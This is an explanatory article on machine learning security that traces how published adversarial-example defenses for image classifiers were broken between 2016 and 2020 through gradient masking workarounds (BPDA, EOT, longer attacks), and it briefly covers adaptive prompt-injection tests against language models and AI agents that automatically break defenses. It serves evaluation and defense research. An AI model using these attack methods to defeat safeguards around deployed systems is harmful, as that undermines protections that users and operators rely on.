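# Attackers and defenders as co-authors in machine learning security, and what their history implies for independent AI safety evaluations

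## What do attack, defense and adaptive evaluation mean in machine learning security?

Machine learning security is the study of how systems that learn from data behave when someone wants them to fail. For example, spammers want a filter to pass their mail, and malware writers want a scanner to classify their code as harmless. Attack researchers mainly publish work showing how such systems, or the protections around them, fail. Defense researchers mainly propose ways to make a system resist attack or detect forgeries. The owners of a defense are the people who designed it, and they have usually been the first to test it. Other researchers have then broken many of those defenses, often soon after publication. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, face the same problem when they have to show that their safeguards hold.

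### Adversarial examples and the size of the change

Most of the early work concerned image classifiers and centered on adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly changed on purpose to make a model get them wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it in a way people could hardly perceive. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different pictures.

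If a model f correctly labels an image x as y, a changed image x′ is an adversarial example when f(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most a small bound, ε. For images, researchers most often measure distance by the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ distance), so no pixel value may change by more than ε.

A common bound is 8/255. Digital images normally store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker under this bound may raise or lower each number by at most 8, about 3 percent of the range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this bound in its public ranking of defended models for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of the ImageNet collection.

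Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation for why such small changes are enough. They started with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction its weight favors, the total shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, or 3,072 values, so many small shifts can add up to a large one. They argued that deep networks behave enough like this simple model to share the weakness. They changed one network's label for a photograph by shifting its pixel values by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

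The bound is meant to guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objected that DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, allowed changes as large as 0.6 of the full range. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid grey, and no classifier could do better than guess. Whether 8/255 is small enough is disputed. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a simple detector catches nearly all the changes that the ranking's standard attack package produces at that size. But the package wasn't designed to evade detectors, so the finding may have more to do with the package than with the bound.

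### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

The bound is one part of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defense. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivial to refute, for instance by swapping the picture for a different one. The attacker's goal also matters. For example, the makers of a malware scanner care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care at all about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious.

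A threat model also limits which attacks can refute a defense. Suppose a defense's owners claim that it protects against changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, and somebody fools the model with a change that is small on a different measure. That result is worth publishing, since users may have assumed more protection than they had, but it does not refute the owners' claim.

Researchers distinguish white-box access, where the attacker has the complete model, including its learned parameters, from black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access varies in how much of the output the attacker sees. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates an attacker who sees the scores the model assigns to possible outputs from one who sees only the finished text.

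White-box access is valuable because it lets the attacker compute a gradient. A model's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss fastest. In projected gradient descent, the most common attack on image models, the attacker moves all the pixel values a small step in those directions, moves any value outside the bound back to the edge, and repeats. With a bound of 8/255, a thousand rounds are usually enough. A black-box attacker has to work by trial and error, which can take more than 100,000 queries.

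Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows a system's design, and they require the system to stay secure anyway. This rule, known as Kerckhoffs' principle, dates from 1883. The defender may still keep a secret, such as an encryption key, as long as it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by using the system. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues apply the principle to defenses that use randomness. They count fresh random numbers for each input as a legitimate secret, but a single fixed set that the defense adds to every output is a poor one, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed output.

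Nasr and colleagues extend the assumption to computing power. They consider a defense insecure if a cluster of processors can break it by running for 24 hours, but they accept that a defense may rely on an attack needing more computation than any existing technology could perform.

Real attackers rarely hold a copy of the model. The guidelines allow for this, and a company defending one particular spam filter against outsiders may reasonably test it differently. But white-box tests are more informative, because a model that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box attackers. Testing only against outsiders doesn't show what happens if the model leaks.

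### A claim about every permitted attack

Once the threat model is fixed, a defense claim is a claim that no permitted attack works. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a formula:

minimize over θ: the average over images of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for a change to the image, S for the set of permitted changes and L for the loss. In the inner part, the attacker finds the permitted change to each image that gives the highest loss, and in the outer part, the defender chooses parameters that keep that loss small.

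The "max" is hard to compute because each image has so many permitted versions. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values under the 8/255 bound (8 steps down, 8 up, or no change), which allows up to 17^3072 versions of the image. Nobody can try them all, and random sampling is likely to miss rare failures that an attacker, who searches deliberately, could find. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure.

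The two sides therefore carry very different burdens of proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to demonstrate only one way past a defense, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. One successful attack within the threat model refutes the defender's claim. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. The defense may work, or the attacker may have stopped too early or made a programming mistake. The defense may also hide the gradient from the attacker's search without removing the errors, a defect called gradient masking.

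In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, the package of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking, and ran it on dozens of published models. One model labeled 79.28 percent of untouched images correctly. It still labeled 79.28 percent correctly under FAB, an attack that relies on gradients, so a tester who ran only FAB would have seen no weakness in the defense. Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients, reduced the model's accuracy to 20.44 percent.

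Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Testing with actual attacks gives only an upper bound on this share, because an input that survives one attack may fail against a better one. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is generally intractable. For some models, mathematicians can prove a lower bound, but it is often well below the true value. A measured attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal, is itself a lower bound, because a stronger attacker might achieve a higher rate.

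### Two attacks on four images

How testers combine attacks also affects the number they report. Suppose a model labels four images correctly, and a tester tries two attacks on each.

| Image | After attack A | After attack B | After the worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct |
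| Robust accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

A tester who reports only attack A, the best single attack, gives the model's accuracy as 50 percent. But a real attacker can use A on the first two images and B on the third. Counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks gives 25 percent. This figure can never be higher than the accuracy under the best single attack, because any image that attack fools is also wrong in the last column. The 25 percent is still an upper bound, since a third attack might fool image 4.

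Averaging the two attacks would give 62.5 percent, the expected result if an attacker chose between them by coin toss. Carlini criticized DEEPSEC for ranking defenses by such averages.

On real models, the gap between the best single attack and the per-image score tends to be small. For one model in Croce and Hein's evaluation, accuracy was 29.10 percent under the best single attack and 26.93 percent under the four attacks together. The model's owners had reported 66.9 percent, and nearly all of that overestimate came from using weak attacks. Per-image scoring is still correct and takes almost no extra effort.

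### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of attacks that were not designed for the defense being tested. In an adaptive attack, the attacker starts from the finished defense and uses knowledge of how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses an informal "no-free-lunch-theorem" to explain why passing a static test is weak evidence of robustness: for any given attack, somebody can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. A defense may therefore pass a static test only because its owners knew which attacks would be used.

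DEEPSEC also erred here by generating adversarial examples against undefended models and replaying them on the defended ones. Carlini compared this to testing one cipher with the exact mathematical pattern that breaks another.

The distinction also applies to language models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. A static test replays known injections. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares static and adaptive tests on one small language model. In the adaptive test, the attacker observed the results and rewrote the injection accordingly. Defenses with low attack success rates on the static test had rates of up to 50 percent on the adaptive one. The attacker had only black-box access, so adapting to a defense does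 not require a copy of the model.

Adaptive tests have been expensive because they took expert labor. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could do the job, which was a fair description of the tools of the time. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues found that the best AI agent they tried could break 21 percent of a set of real published defenses on its own. In the experiments behind *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote new attack algorithms that beat the existing ones, and the researchers proposed this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense. It is becoming harder to justify a static test on the grounds that no expert attacker was available.

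### Why owners are poorly placed to test their own defense

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues say that researchers who have put great effort into making a defense work must then "completely switch their frame of mind" and try as hard as they can to show that it does not. This is difficult. By then the standard attacks have probably failed, and it is easy to take that as confirmation that the defense works.

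Owners can overestimate a defense even when they act in good faith, because mistakes in a security test make the defense look stronger than it is. When a bug in the training code makes a model worse, its owners see a poor result and look for the cause. But they have little reason to look for a bug that weakens the attack, because it produces the high robust accuracy they hoped for. Owners also tend to test against the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defense.

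Croce and Hein's results fit this account. They ran the same four attacks on 49 models, without adapting them to the individual defenses, and in every case but one found lower robust accuracy than the owners had reported. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models but was smaller for the rest, often only two or three points, so many owners' figures had been reasonably close.

An outsider has the opposite problem, with enough motive to break the defense but less understanding of it. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested a group of defenses in 2018, they spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. An outsider who rebuilds a defense badly may break something its owners never proposed. An outsider's failed attack is as ambiguous as an owner's, but a successful attack on the original model requires little trust in the attacker, because anyone with the model can run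 the adversarial example, check the label and measure how far the example is from the unaltered input.

Each side therefore has something the other needs, and they have supplied it through four forms of contact. In the most distant, one side publishes a paper and the other answers with its own. In the second, attackers notify a defense's owners before publication so that the owners can check the findings and reply. Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the owners of all thirteen defenses they had broken, and the owners of twelve confirmed the results. In the third, an exchange of code, owners share their programs or trained models, or attackers share their attacks. Croce and Hein obtained some models privately from the owners, but several other owners they asked did not reply or had nothing to give.

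The closest form is shared authorship of a joint paper, which has both attack and defense researchers as authors. The 2019 guidelines are an example. Carlini and Athalye had broken many defenses, and their co-authors Mądry and Tsipras had built one of the few that held up. A defense researcher who co-authors a joint paper may not own the defense under test. For example, Mądry was also an author of the 2020 paper on the thirteen broken defenses, none of which was his.

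## How were published defenses broken between 2016 and 2020?

Between 2016 and 2020, attack researchers tested dozens of published defenses for image classifiers by attacking them under the threat models the defenders had chosen. Nearly all failed at least in part. Many had relied on gradient masking.

### Defensive distillation

In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defense that changes how a classifier turns its calculations into probabilities. A classifier first computes one number per class, known as a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits z into probabilities:

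softmax(z, T)_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the defender trains one network at a high temperature, then trains a second network with the same architecture at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. The second network then runs at T = 1. This was meant to make it smoother than an ordinary network, so that small changes to an image would have little effect on its output.

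The paper tested the defense against a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. The gradients also shrank by a factor of up to 10^30, and the paper attributed the improvement to this.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner modified the same attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. It succeeded on 96.4 percent of MNIST images at T = 100, the strongest setting, changing about 36 pixels per image on average. Against an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86 percent of the time and needed about 45 pixels. The comparison slightly favors the ordinary network because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack to distilled ones, but it gives no sign that distillation protected the network.

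That same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that takes a single step along the gradient. The two findings are compatible because the attacks were different. In August, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks, one for each of three common distance measures. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a variant.

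### How gradient masking works

Distillation is a good example of gradient masking because the cause is simple arithmetic. Training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100 before the softmax. To give confident answers despite the division, the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average of 482 for the distilled network, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary one.

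At test time the temperature goes back to 1, so the logits are no longer divided. Suppose the logits of the top two classes differ by 5 in an ordinary network. The second class then has a probability of about 0.7 percent. A small change to the image changes that probability slightly, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. In the distilled network the same two logits differ by about 500, and the second class has a probability of about 10^-217. The usual 32-bit format can't hold positive numbers smaller than about 10^-45, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image.

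The adversarial examples still exist, because dividing all the logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest. An attacker can therefore restore the division to get a network with the same labels and a usable gradient. This was the most important change Carlini and Wagner made in July. In August they varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and how much their new attack had to change an image. Restoring the division did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

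### Ten detectors in 2017

Some defense researchers then tried to detect adversarial examples and reject them, which seemed easier than labeling them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detectors in the first seven papers to propose them, a selection rule that kept them from picking out the weak ones. They had to rebuild most of the detectors because the code for seven was unavailable, even on request.

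All ten detectors failed against an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were also much less effective than believed against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. For example, one detector, which reads the inner layers of the network, was reported to catch 99 percent of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that did not try to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 percent and wrongly flagged 28 percent of normal images. When they did try to evade it, they succeeded completely.

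The attackers usually merged the classifier and the detector into one function. They added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to the ten ordinary ones and gave it the highest score whenever the detector flagged an input. A standard targeted attack on this function, aimed at one of the ten ordinary classes, then fools both the classifier and the detector.

One detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. The digits are surrounded by a black border, and standard attacks leave faint grey marks on it. This difference disappears on CIFAR-10, where the pictures fill the frame, and even on MNIST an attacker can leave the border unchanged.

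The hardest detector to evade switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60 percent of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly good defense. They worked out that their combined function was too uneven for the search, so they instead attacked several copies of the network at once, each with random parts switched off. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger, though people still could not see them, and Carlini and Wagner called the detector the only one they had not completely broken.

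### Nine conference defenses in 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defenses in papers accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The team broke six of those completely and one partly, but could not refute the claims made for the two defenses that did not rely on it.

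"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) describes three reasons why gradients failed to guide attacks on published defenses. Some defenses contained a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Others were random, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. A third group put the input through so many successive calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

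Defenders' own results sometimes suggested that their evaluations were flawed. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its defenders combined it with adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples made during training, and reported 80 percent accuracy under a white-box attack. But a black-box attack, which used adversarial examples made on a different model, reduced accuracy to 67 percent. The white-box attack had full access to the defended model and should have done at least as well, so its search had probably missed adversarial examples.

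The remedy for steps without a useful slope is the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. To compute a gradient, a computer first runs the model forward to get an output and then works backward through the layers, multiplying their slopes. Suppose the defender cleans up each image with a function g before passing it to the classifier f. If g has no useful slope, the backward calculation breaks down. But the output of g is supposed to look like its input, so the attacker can pretend on the way back that g did nothing:

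∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker cleans the current image x̂ with the real g, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and uses that gradient to change x̂. For other kinds of steps, the attacker finds a smooth function close to the real one and uses it only on the backward pass. The forward pass keeps the real step, so the attack still targets the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack was far weaker or failed entirely.

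Thermometer encoding with l levels turns a pixel value x into l entries, where the k-th entry is 1 if x is above k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This function is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues replaced it on the backward pass with min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), which rises steadily once x passes k/l. Accuracy fell from 80 to 30 percent for the model with adversarial training, and from 50 percent to zero for the model without it.

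For random defenses the remedy is Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. If the defense applies a random change t to each image, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws of t:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

One defense resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many of these as "computationally impossible". But the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients, so an attacker can estimate it well enough from a sample of combinations at each step. This method, called Expectation over Transformation (EOT), reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

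Attackers can also combine the remedies for randomness and for the lack of a useful gradient. One paper proposed two defenses with both features, which rebuilt images from random pieces. The strongest defense in that paper kept accuracy above 60 percent in the paper's own tests, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial training was one of the two defenses that survived the 2018 study, but nobody had yet made it work on ImageNet, which has many more classes than CIFAR-10. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to do so and added a second term to the training loss:

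loss = J + λ × average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

J is the usual loss for adversarial training, x is an image, x′ is its adversarial version, and f gives the logits. The extra term penalizes the network for treating the two versions differently, and λ sets the penalty's size. For changes of up to 16/255, they reported 27.9 percent accuracy under targeted white-box attacks, compared with 3.9 percent for their adversarial training alone and 1.5 percent for the best earlier defense. None of their attacks ran for more than ten steps.

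Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran the attack for longer on the defense's released code and models. Raising the number of steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 98.6 percent of the time. The defense had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

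Kurakin and Goodfellow had both developed standard attacks, so the weak test did not come from a lack of attack expertise. It may have come partly from misapplying a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues, who had advised judging ImageNet attacks by whether they produce a chosen label, because confusing two similar dog breeds means little. Kannan and colleagues followed this advice in training and testing their defense. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the advice was meant for attackers. Forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any error at all, so resisting targeted attacks is a weaker achievement for a defender.

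The defenders acknowledged the result but said they had obtained their published figures with other models, which they had not released, so the 0.6 percent applies to the released models. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) was less critical of the main method, adversarial logit pairing. It found that the method might give some real robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but that the gain was much smaller than the defenders had claimed. Two variants from the defenders' paper that needed less computation only made the attacker's search harder.

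### Thirteen defenses in 2020

By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether those attacks were good enough. They selected thirteen defenses, each based on a different idea, from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and reported results for all of them. They got past all thirteen, though some of the defenses kept part of their robustness.

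Breaking these defenses required no new attack techniques. One defense, a group of networks trained to disagree with each other, had 48.4 percent accuracy in its original evaluation, which ran common attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced this to 26 percent, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10 percent. Repeating the attack from different starting points reduced it to 7 percent, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

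The table gives accuracy under attack for some of the defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies, and for adversarial logit pairing. The image datasets and the size of the permitted changes differ between rows, so the table does not rank the defenses.

| Year of break | Defense | Owners' figure | After the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Random resizing and positioning | 32.8% | 0% |
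| 2018 | PixelDefend (moves each image closer to typical images) | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Adversarial logit pairing | 27.9% | 0.6% |
| 2020 | k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Error-correcting codes (many yes-or-no classifiers) | 57% | under 5% |
| 2020 | Ensemble diversity (networks trained to disagree) | 48.4% | 0% |
| 2020 | Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% |
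| 2020 | ME-Net (deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image) with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| 2020 | Asymmetrical adversarial training (one detector per class) | 55% | 37% |

Much of the robustness in the higher figures in the last column comes from adversarial training. The mixup model scored 42.5 percent with its defense switched off, so blending the images added almost nothing. ME-Net with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, which scores over 40 percent on the same type of network. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training also did worse than adversarial training alone. This is probably because the training examples came from an attack that the defense itself had weakened, so the model never learned to resist a strong one.

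Tramèr and colleagues found that ME-Net's underlying classifier had gained some real robustness from training on damaged images, even without adversarial training. They had also expected the last defense in the table to hold, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right". But the designers' adaptive attack tried to raise the score of every wrong detector, when fooling the defense required raising only one.

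### The case of k-Winners-Take-All

After each layer, an ordinary network typically sets negative values to zero. k-Winners-Take-All instead keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero. The version that Tramèr and colleagues tested kept a tenth of the values. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, and the output then jumps. The defense's designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless. Had this worked, it would have contradicted the lesson most attack researchers drew from the 2018 study.

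The defense looked strong because the usual attacks failed. When its designers combined it with adversarial training, they measured 50.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8/255. They knew that gradient attacks might fail even against a weak defense, so they also trained a separate copy of the network and tested the original on adversarial examples made with the copy. They considered this the strongest black-box attack, and the defense withstood it too.

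But such transfer attacks are often weak, and even good ones typically succeed less than half the time. Two networks with the same design can end up very different inside if they start from different random values. The defenders had not tried black-box attacks that query the defended model itself.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran the standard gradient attack for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss jumped up and down without improving, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck. They then plotted the model's output while moving an image a tiny distance in a random direction. The plot showed flat stretches with sudden jumps between them, all within changes of 0.1 percent. The gradient was correct on each stretch but gave no information about what lay beyond the next jump.

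The attackers needed the overall slope of the surface, so they averaged the gradients at many random points around the image, at distances comparable to the permitted change. EOT uses the same averaging, but here the attackers supplied the randomness. With 20,000 points per step and 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0.16 percent with adversarial training and to zero without it.

That is about two million gradient calculations per image, so the defense did make attacks require a lot of computation. But it also removed nearly all the protection that adversarial training normally gives.

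### How long the defenses lasted

The dates below are the months in which the papers first appeared on arXiv, a public server for research papers.

| Defense | Published | Broken | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | July 2016 | 8 months |
| One detection paper | December 2016 | May 2017 | 5 months |
| Two detection papers | February 2017 | May 2017 | 3 months |
| One detection paper | March 2017 | May 2017 | 2 months |
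| Two detection papers | April 2017 | May 2017 | 1 month |
| Adversarial logit pairing | March 2018 | July 2018 | 4 months |

The defenses in five of these eight papers lasted three months or less. The table omits the defenses in the two conference studies and the seventh detection paper, which Carlini and Wagner cite only as a 2017 workshop paper. The 2018 study appeared in February 2018, before the conference met. Some of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study lasted longer, as the oldest dated from 2018.

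The table contains only defenses that somebody chose to attack, so these gaps are not typical lifetimes. The gaps for the detectors also depend on when Carlini and Wagner finished their study. Much of this work came from very few people. Carlini was an author of every break study described here except the two on logit pairing. A defense that went unbroken for years might have been robust, or this small group might never have noticed it.

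### Why adversarial training and certified defenses held up better

Adversarial training has no component that hides the gradient, and it trains the model to correct the errors that an attacker will look for. Mądry and colleagues had also checked their version for the usual signs of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues could reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 only to 47 percent when they changed each pixel by up to 0.031 of its full range, which did not contradict what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. The other defense that survived in 2018 was a relative of adversarial training. Its developers had claimed only 16 percent accuracy for changes about half as large, and the attack reduced that to 15 percent.

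This robustness takes a lot of computation because every attack step during training requires a full backward pass through the network. Kannan and colleagues therefore estimated the total training time by multiplying the normal time by the number of steps. Their ImageNet training took about six days on 53 machines, each with a graphics processor, and adversarial training alone still gave only 3.9 percent accuracy. A model trained against small changes to every pixel also gains little protection against changes that are small by some other measure of distance.

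A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that no change up to a given size can alter the model's answer. If the proof and the code are correct, no attack within that limit can succeed, so Athalye and colleagues left the two certified defenses at the 2018 conference out of their study. Kannan and colleagues noted that the changes covered by these proofs were small compared with those that adversarial training appeared to withstand, so they chose to build on adversarial training.

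## How did adaptive evaluation become the expected standard?

Adaptive testing went from rare to routine in about three years. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that defenders had tested almost none of their defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from small samples, the ten detectors and the nine conference defenses. Defenders had also become more willing to share code. Code for most of the 2017 detectors had been unavailable, but defenders had published it or supplied it on request for all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study.

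Attacks still broke all thirteen defenses, because running an adaptive attack is much easier than running a good one. Many defenders reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without working out how to change it for their own. Such an attack was adapted to the earlier defense, so against a new one it is close to a static test.

Other owners chose the wrong loss function for their attack. The attack searches for an image that raises this loss, so a higher loss should always mean that the image is closer to fooling the defense. If it doesn't, even a perfect search can fail, and more steps or computing power won't help.

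Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier break papers were partly responsible, since these usually presented the attack that worked and left out how the attackers had found it. In their own paper, they describe each attack from the first reading of the defense to the final result. Their attacks were also simpler than the defenders' own. They started with something close to ordinary gradient search and added complexity only when that failed, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails.

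### The 2019 guidelines

In their joint guidelines of February 2019, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who propose a defense to consider every attack that might defeat it and to show that none does. They describe tests that use attacks not adapted to the defense as "of very limited utility".

Owners should start with a precise threat model and then attack the whole defense. If a system cleans up an image, classifies it and runs a detector on it, an adversarial example has to survive the cleanup, fool the classifier and evade the detector.

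The guidelines also recommend that owners check that the attack itself works. Most of these sanity checks involve changing one thing about the attack and comparing the result with what must logically follow.

| Change to the test | Expected result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Allow larger changes to the image | Success rate rises, reaching 100 percent when there is no limit |
| Use many steps instead of one | Success rate rises |
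| Double an already large number of steps | Success rate stays the same |
| Attack without using gradients | Success rate falls |
| Try random changes instead of searching | Success rate falls |
| Fix the random choices in a random defense | Attack succeeds |

Some of the defenses in the previous section fail these checks. The accuracy of adversarial logit pairing kept dropping as attackers added steps, and thermometer encoding did worse against a black-box attack than against a white-box one.

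Finally, owners should release their code and trained models, and the released model should be the one behind the published figures. In the dispute over adversarial logit pairing, the defense's owners could answer that the attackers had broken a different model from the one in the paper. Releasing code also saves outsiders a lot of work. If Athalye and colleagues had not had to rebuild the ICLR 2018 defenses, they might have tested up to six times as many in the same time. According to the guidelines, only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

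The first item on the checklist is "Do not mindlessly follow this list". A useless defense could satisfy every item, and one of the strongest defenses known, adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues presented it, did not satisfy them all. Carlini and colleagues had compiled the list from past mistakes and expected researchers to make different ones in future. They put the text in a public repository so that others could update it.

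### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein found in 2020 that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could badly overestimate how robust their defenses were. They thought this was because someone had to tune the attack by hand for each new defense. Their AutoAttack removes most of that tuning.

Two of its four attacks are forms of projected gradient descent that set their own step size. They begin with steps twice as large as the bound. At fixed checkpoints, they halve the step and continue from the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

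One of these two attacks also uses a new loss, which in its basic form is:

loss = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z_first − z_third)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_first and z_third are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 5 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/8. If a defender multiplies all the logits by 100, which is roughly what defensive distillation did, the loss is −500/800, the same value. The gradient therefore stays usable where the ordinary loss's gradient would round to zero. One model in the evaluation had 79.67 percent accuracy when the attack used the ordinary loss and 41.16 percent when it used the new one.

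Besides the 49 models mentioned earlier, Croce and Hein tested defenses with random components. In all nine results for these defenses, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy their creators had reported, by more than ten percentage points in seven. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense, not as the ultimate attack.

A fixed package of attacks can still miss a weakness that its designers did not anticipate. For example, the k-Winners-Take-All paper reported 52.4 percent accuracy for one model, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5 percent. Running AutoAttack's random-search attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4 percent. AutoAttack showed that the reported figure was wrong, but only the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defense showed that the defense had almost no robustness.

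Croce and colleagues designed the RobustBench ranking with this limit in mind. They accept only models that have usable gradients, contain no randomness and do not run a search of their own while classifying. The first condition excludes thermometer encoding, for instance. Most defenses that break these rules only make the attacker's search harder. But the rules would also exclude a good defense that broke them, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias.

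They also added a warning to AutoAttack that appears when the random-search attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks, a sign of possible gradient masking. Of the more than 120 evaluations in the ranking at the time, only that of k-Winners-Take-All triggered the warning.

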